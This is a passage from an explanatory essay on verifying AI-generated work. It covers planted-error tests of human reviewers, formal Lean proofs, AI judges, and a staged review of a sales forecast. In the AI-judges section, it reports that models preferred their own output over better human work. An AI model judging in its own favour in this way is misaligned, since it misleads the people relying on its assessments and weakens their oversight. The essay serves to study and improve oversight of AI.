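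In one example, an AI agent auditing patient records might have to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and report its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 probably needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

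A hospital would want much better than 76%. The method also requires an assumption about how well the human reviewers perform, so a company has to measure their performance too. If it simply assumed they caught every error, it would adopt a rule that seemed adequate but failed in use.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts the image of a gun or a knife into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells her it was a test. A company could test an analyst in the same way, by moving the advertising figures in a sound forecast by one week and seeing whether he notices. Planting errors also means the analyst encounters them more often, which may help keep him alert.

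*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a careful version of the test, designed for AI systems that evaluate chemistry results. It takes a case that an expert has verified and makes copies with exactly one fact changed. The altered copies measure how many errors the checker catches, and the original measures false alarms. If an altered copy also differed in tone or layout, nobody could be sure what the checker had reacted to. The same design would suit human reviewers.

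The company should then score both rates together. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend *signal detection theory*, which separates a person's ability to tell wrong work from right from her general readiness to object. The usual measure of ability is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors but also rejects 50% of correct work scores 0.84. A second reviewer, who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of correct work, scores 1.64. She catches fewer errors but is much better at telling errors from correct work, and the company could probably improve her catch rate by asking her to flag more. A person who guesses scores 0, however many errors she catches. The marketing manager, with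 a 25% catch rate and a 12.5% false-alarm rate, scores about 0.48.

Peh and colleagues, who designed their own commercial-style test of how well people work with AI, raise a problem that airports do not have. A reviewer can paste the forecast into a chatbot and pass on whatever it finds. The researchers call the success rate of this shortcut the *AI floor*. If the floor is c and a reviewer's chance of success is P, the floor multiplies the information a test item gives about her ability by 1 − c/P. If a chatbot finds the planted error 60% of the time and she finds it 80% of the time, the item gives only a quarter as much information about her as it would if the chatbot always missed the error. The company should therefore try each planted error on a current AI first, and try again whenever the model changes. If the AI reliably finds the error, the company may not need a person to look for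 it.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%. If she catches 40 of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%. An expert has to write those fifty errors, and they should resemble the mistakes the AI makes. If they are mostly typos, a reviewer can score well and still be unable to spot an unsuitable method. The company also has to remove every planted error before anyone orders stock based on it.

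Some people in the drug industry want to make this kind of testing routine. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, most of them at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and the clinical research company IQVIA, propose a framework for AI agents that help to run drug trials. A company first assesses how dangerous a use of AI is without counting any safeguards. Human review is then treated as one of the safeguards, and the company must specify and validate it as part of the workflow. Nobody could therefore call a risky use safe merely because a person looks at the output. Burugupalli and colleagues have applied the framework to four example workflows but have not shown that it reduces errors.

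Green's demand that agencies show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm would have the same effect in government. A practical way to meet it is to plant errors and count how many the officials catch. An agency that found its officials caught 20% of the algorithm's mistakes would have to improve the review, restrict the algorithm or admit that the review was mostly for show.

### Tests and proofs that a computer can check

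A computer performs a check the same way the thousandth time as the first. The simplest machine check is a software test, which runs a program on an example and compares the result with the right answer. A test catches only the faults that its writer thought of. In the coding experiment, wrong programs passed all the tests supplied with them.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" and the rules of logic. People usually write these proofs in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. A sound kernel will reject a step that doesn't follow, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it.

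Formal proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the test programs that developers use to run these libraries on many unusual inputs. They establish that, in a mathematical model of a particular chip and operating system, the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input below 64 megabytes.

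That is a much stronger guarantee than a human reviewer could give. But a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. If the AI adds up the wrong column of the manager's spreadsheet, a proof of this kind would not reveal the mistake.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much a machine check can achieve. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, that runs to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read in a reasonable time. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) lists the checks he ran that day with the help of an AI coding tool. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and two independently written kernels accepted the full proof.

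The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements. The first two concern whether the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers had accepted the proof, two of which come with a proof that they can't accept a false one. The other two requirements concern whether it proves the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two separate programs had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

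A person still has to judge whether the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, explains why this needs care when AI has written the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

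The same problem occurs in everyday programming. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of prices, and asks for a proof that each price in the result is at least as high as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company also needed to require that the result contain the same prices as the original. Anyone can understand that requirement once somebody points it out, but omissions are the kind of error that non-experts find hardest to notice.

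Formal proof therefore reduces the expert's job but doesn't remove it. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to understand a short statement instead of 17 million lines. But someone has to be able to write down what counts as a correct answer, and, as Fahn and Li note, most work in organisations doesn't allow this. A computer can confirm that the manager's 27 weekly totals match the company's accounts, but it can't prove that a random forest was a sensible choice, because nobody has formally defined "sensible".

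### AI systems as judges

Where no proof is possible, a company could ask another AI to decide whether the work is good enough. This AI would make the final decision, rather than point out possible faults for a person to consider. It costs very little and can read every forecast on the day it appears.

The evidence that AI can review work requiring judgement is poor. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, when guessing would have matched about 50%. *TASTE* estimates that human judges would agree on 77%. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. General progress in AI has evidently not carried over to this task.

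Research proposals are especially hard to judge, since even experts often disagree about them. But the research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the model that wrote the manager's forecast also judged it against an analyst's, it might choose its own even if the analyst's was better. A model from another company may well make the same errors.

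AI judges have trouble with technical work too. In July 2026, Lavinda asked the free version of ChatGPT to evaluate five chemistry results that each contained a deliberate error, and a sixth that was sound. It caught three of the errors, and found the other two after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. In one of those two, it recognised that the units were wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on them. It also raised speculative doubts about the sound result. The pilot had only six conversations, and Lavinda marked them alone, so it is weak evidence about error rates. But it suggests that a company should test separately whether an AI judge detects a fault and whether it can repair one.

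A company can test an AI judge on a thousand planted errors overnight, while a human analyst would need months to check them. If the judge catches nearly all the mismatched dates but few of the unsuitable methods, the company can trust it with the dates and nothing else. The company also has to monitor the people who check after the judge, because Fahn and Li cite evidence that people check less carefully once an algorithm has checked first. An AI judge that catches half of the errors could leave the company no better off if the analyst then misses more of the rest.

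### A review for the sales forecast

The manager's company can combine these designs, because different parts of her forecast need different checkers. Analysts are the scarcest, so the company can give them only the checks that nobody else can do.

1. *An analyst writes the procedure once.* She decides how much data a forecast needs, which methods are acceptable, and which simple forecast the AI has to beat, such as last year's sales adjusted for the recent trend. She may well reject the 27 weeks at this point, because half a year of sales can't show what happens in every season, and ask for three years of figures.

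2. *The company decides which forecasts matter most.* Any forecast that determines a large order of stock goes to an analyst, whatever the AI says about its own confidence. The manager's forecast of television sales is one of these.

3. *The manager writes down what she knows before she sees the AI's answer.* She lists the promotions, public holidays, price changes and competitors' launches that could affect the quarter, and gives a rough figure of her own.

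4. *A computer checks the data and tests the method.* It confirms that the sales totals match the accounts, that every week appears once, and that each week's advertising sits beside the right week's sales. It then has the AI forecast several past quarters using only the figures available at the time. If the AI does worse than the simple forecast, the company uses the simple forecast.

5. *The manager checks the forecast against her list.* She may flag a problem but not change the numbers. She signs only for the dates and events, which she is able to judge.

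6. *The analyst makes her own rough estimate, then reads the AI's.* She has the manager's flags and the results of the tests on past quarters in front of her. Her job is to judge the method and the margin of error, and to decide whether the forecast can go out.

7. *The company tests the review itself.* It slips planted errors and verified forecasts into the analyst's queue, withdraws them afterwards, and records both of her rates. At the end of each quarter it compares the real forecasts with actual sales. When it changes its AI model, it repeats the tests.

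Invented but plausible numbers can illustrate what this might achieve. Suppose the company's managers request 200 forecasts a year, and 25 are wrong. Forty of the 200 determine large orders, and five of those 40 are wrong. The computer's checks get a fifth of the errors corrected. The managers flag a quarter of the remaining wrong forecasts and an eighth of the correct ones. The analyst fixes three-quarters of the errors she sees, without making any correct forecast wrong. She also reviews a random sample of 18 forecasts that nobody flagged, to find out what the managers are missing.

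| Stage | Forecasts examined | Errors fixed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's drafts | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Computer checks | 200 | 5 | 20 |
| Analyst reads every forecast for a large order | 40 | 3 | 17 |
| Analyst reads other forecasts that managers flagged | 22 | 3 | 14 |
| Analyst reads a random sample of the rest | 18 | 1 | 13 |

Thirteen errors remain, more than half of the total, but only one affects a large order, down from five. The analyst reads 80 forecasts instead of 200. If she read all 200, five errors would remain, and the company could decide whether fixing another eight in less important forecasts was worth 120 more reviews. If she catches far fewer planted errors than the three-quarters assumed here, the company will find out. With 20 planted errors a year, the estimate of her catch rate would be rough at first but useful after two or three years.

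The analysts may still have no time before Friday, when the sales director wants the figure. In that case, the manager can send the simple forecast with a note that no statistician has reviewed it. The company can then order enough televisions for the first few weeks and decide on the rest when an analyst is free. Two deliveries might cost a little more, but the company would not fill a warehouse based on a number that nobody had been able to check.
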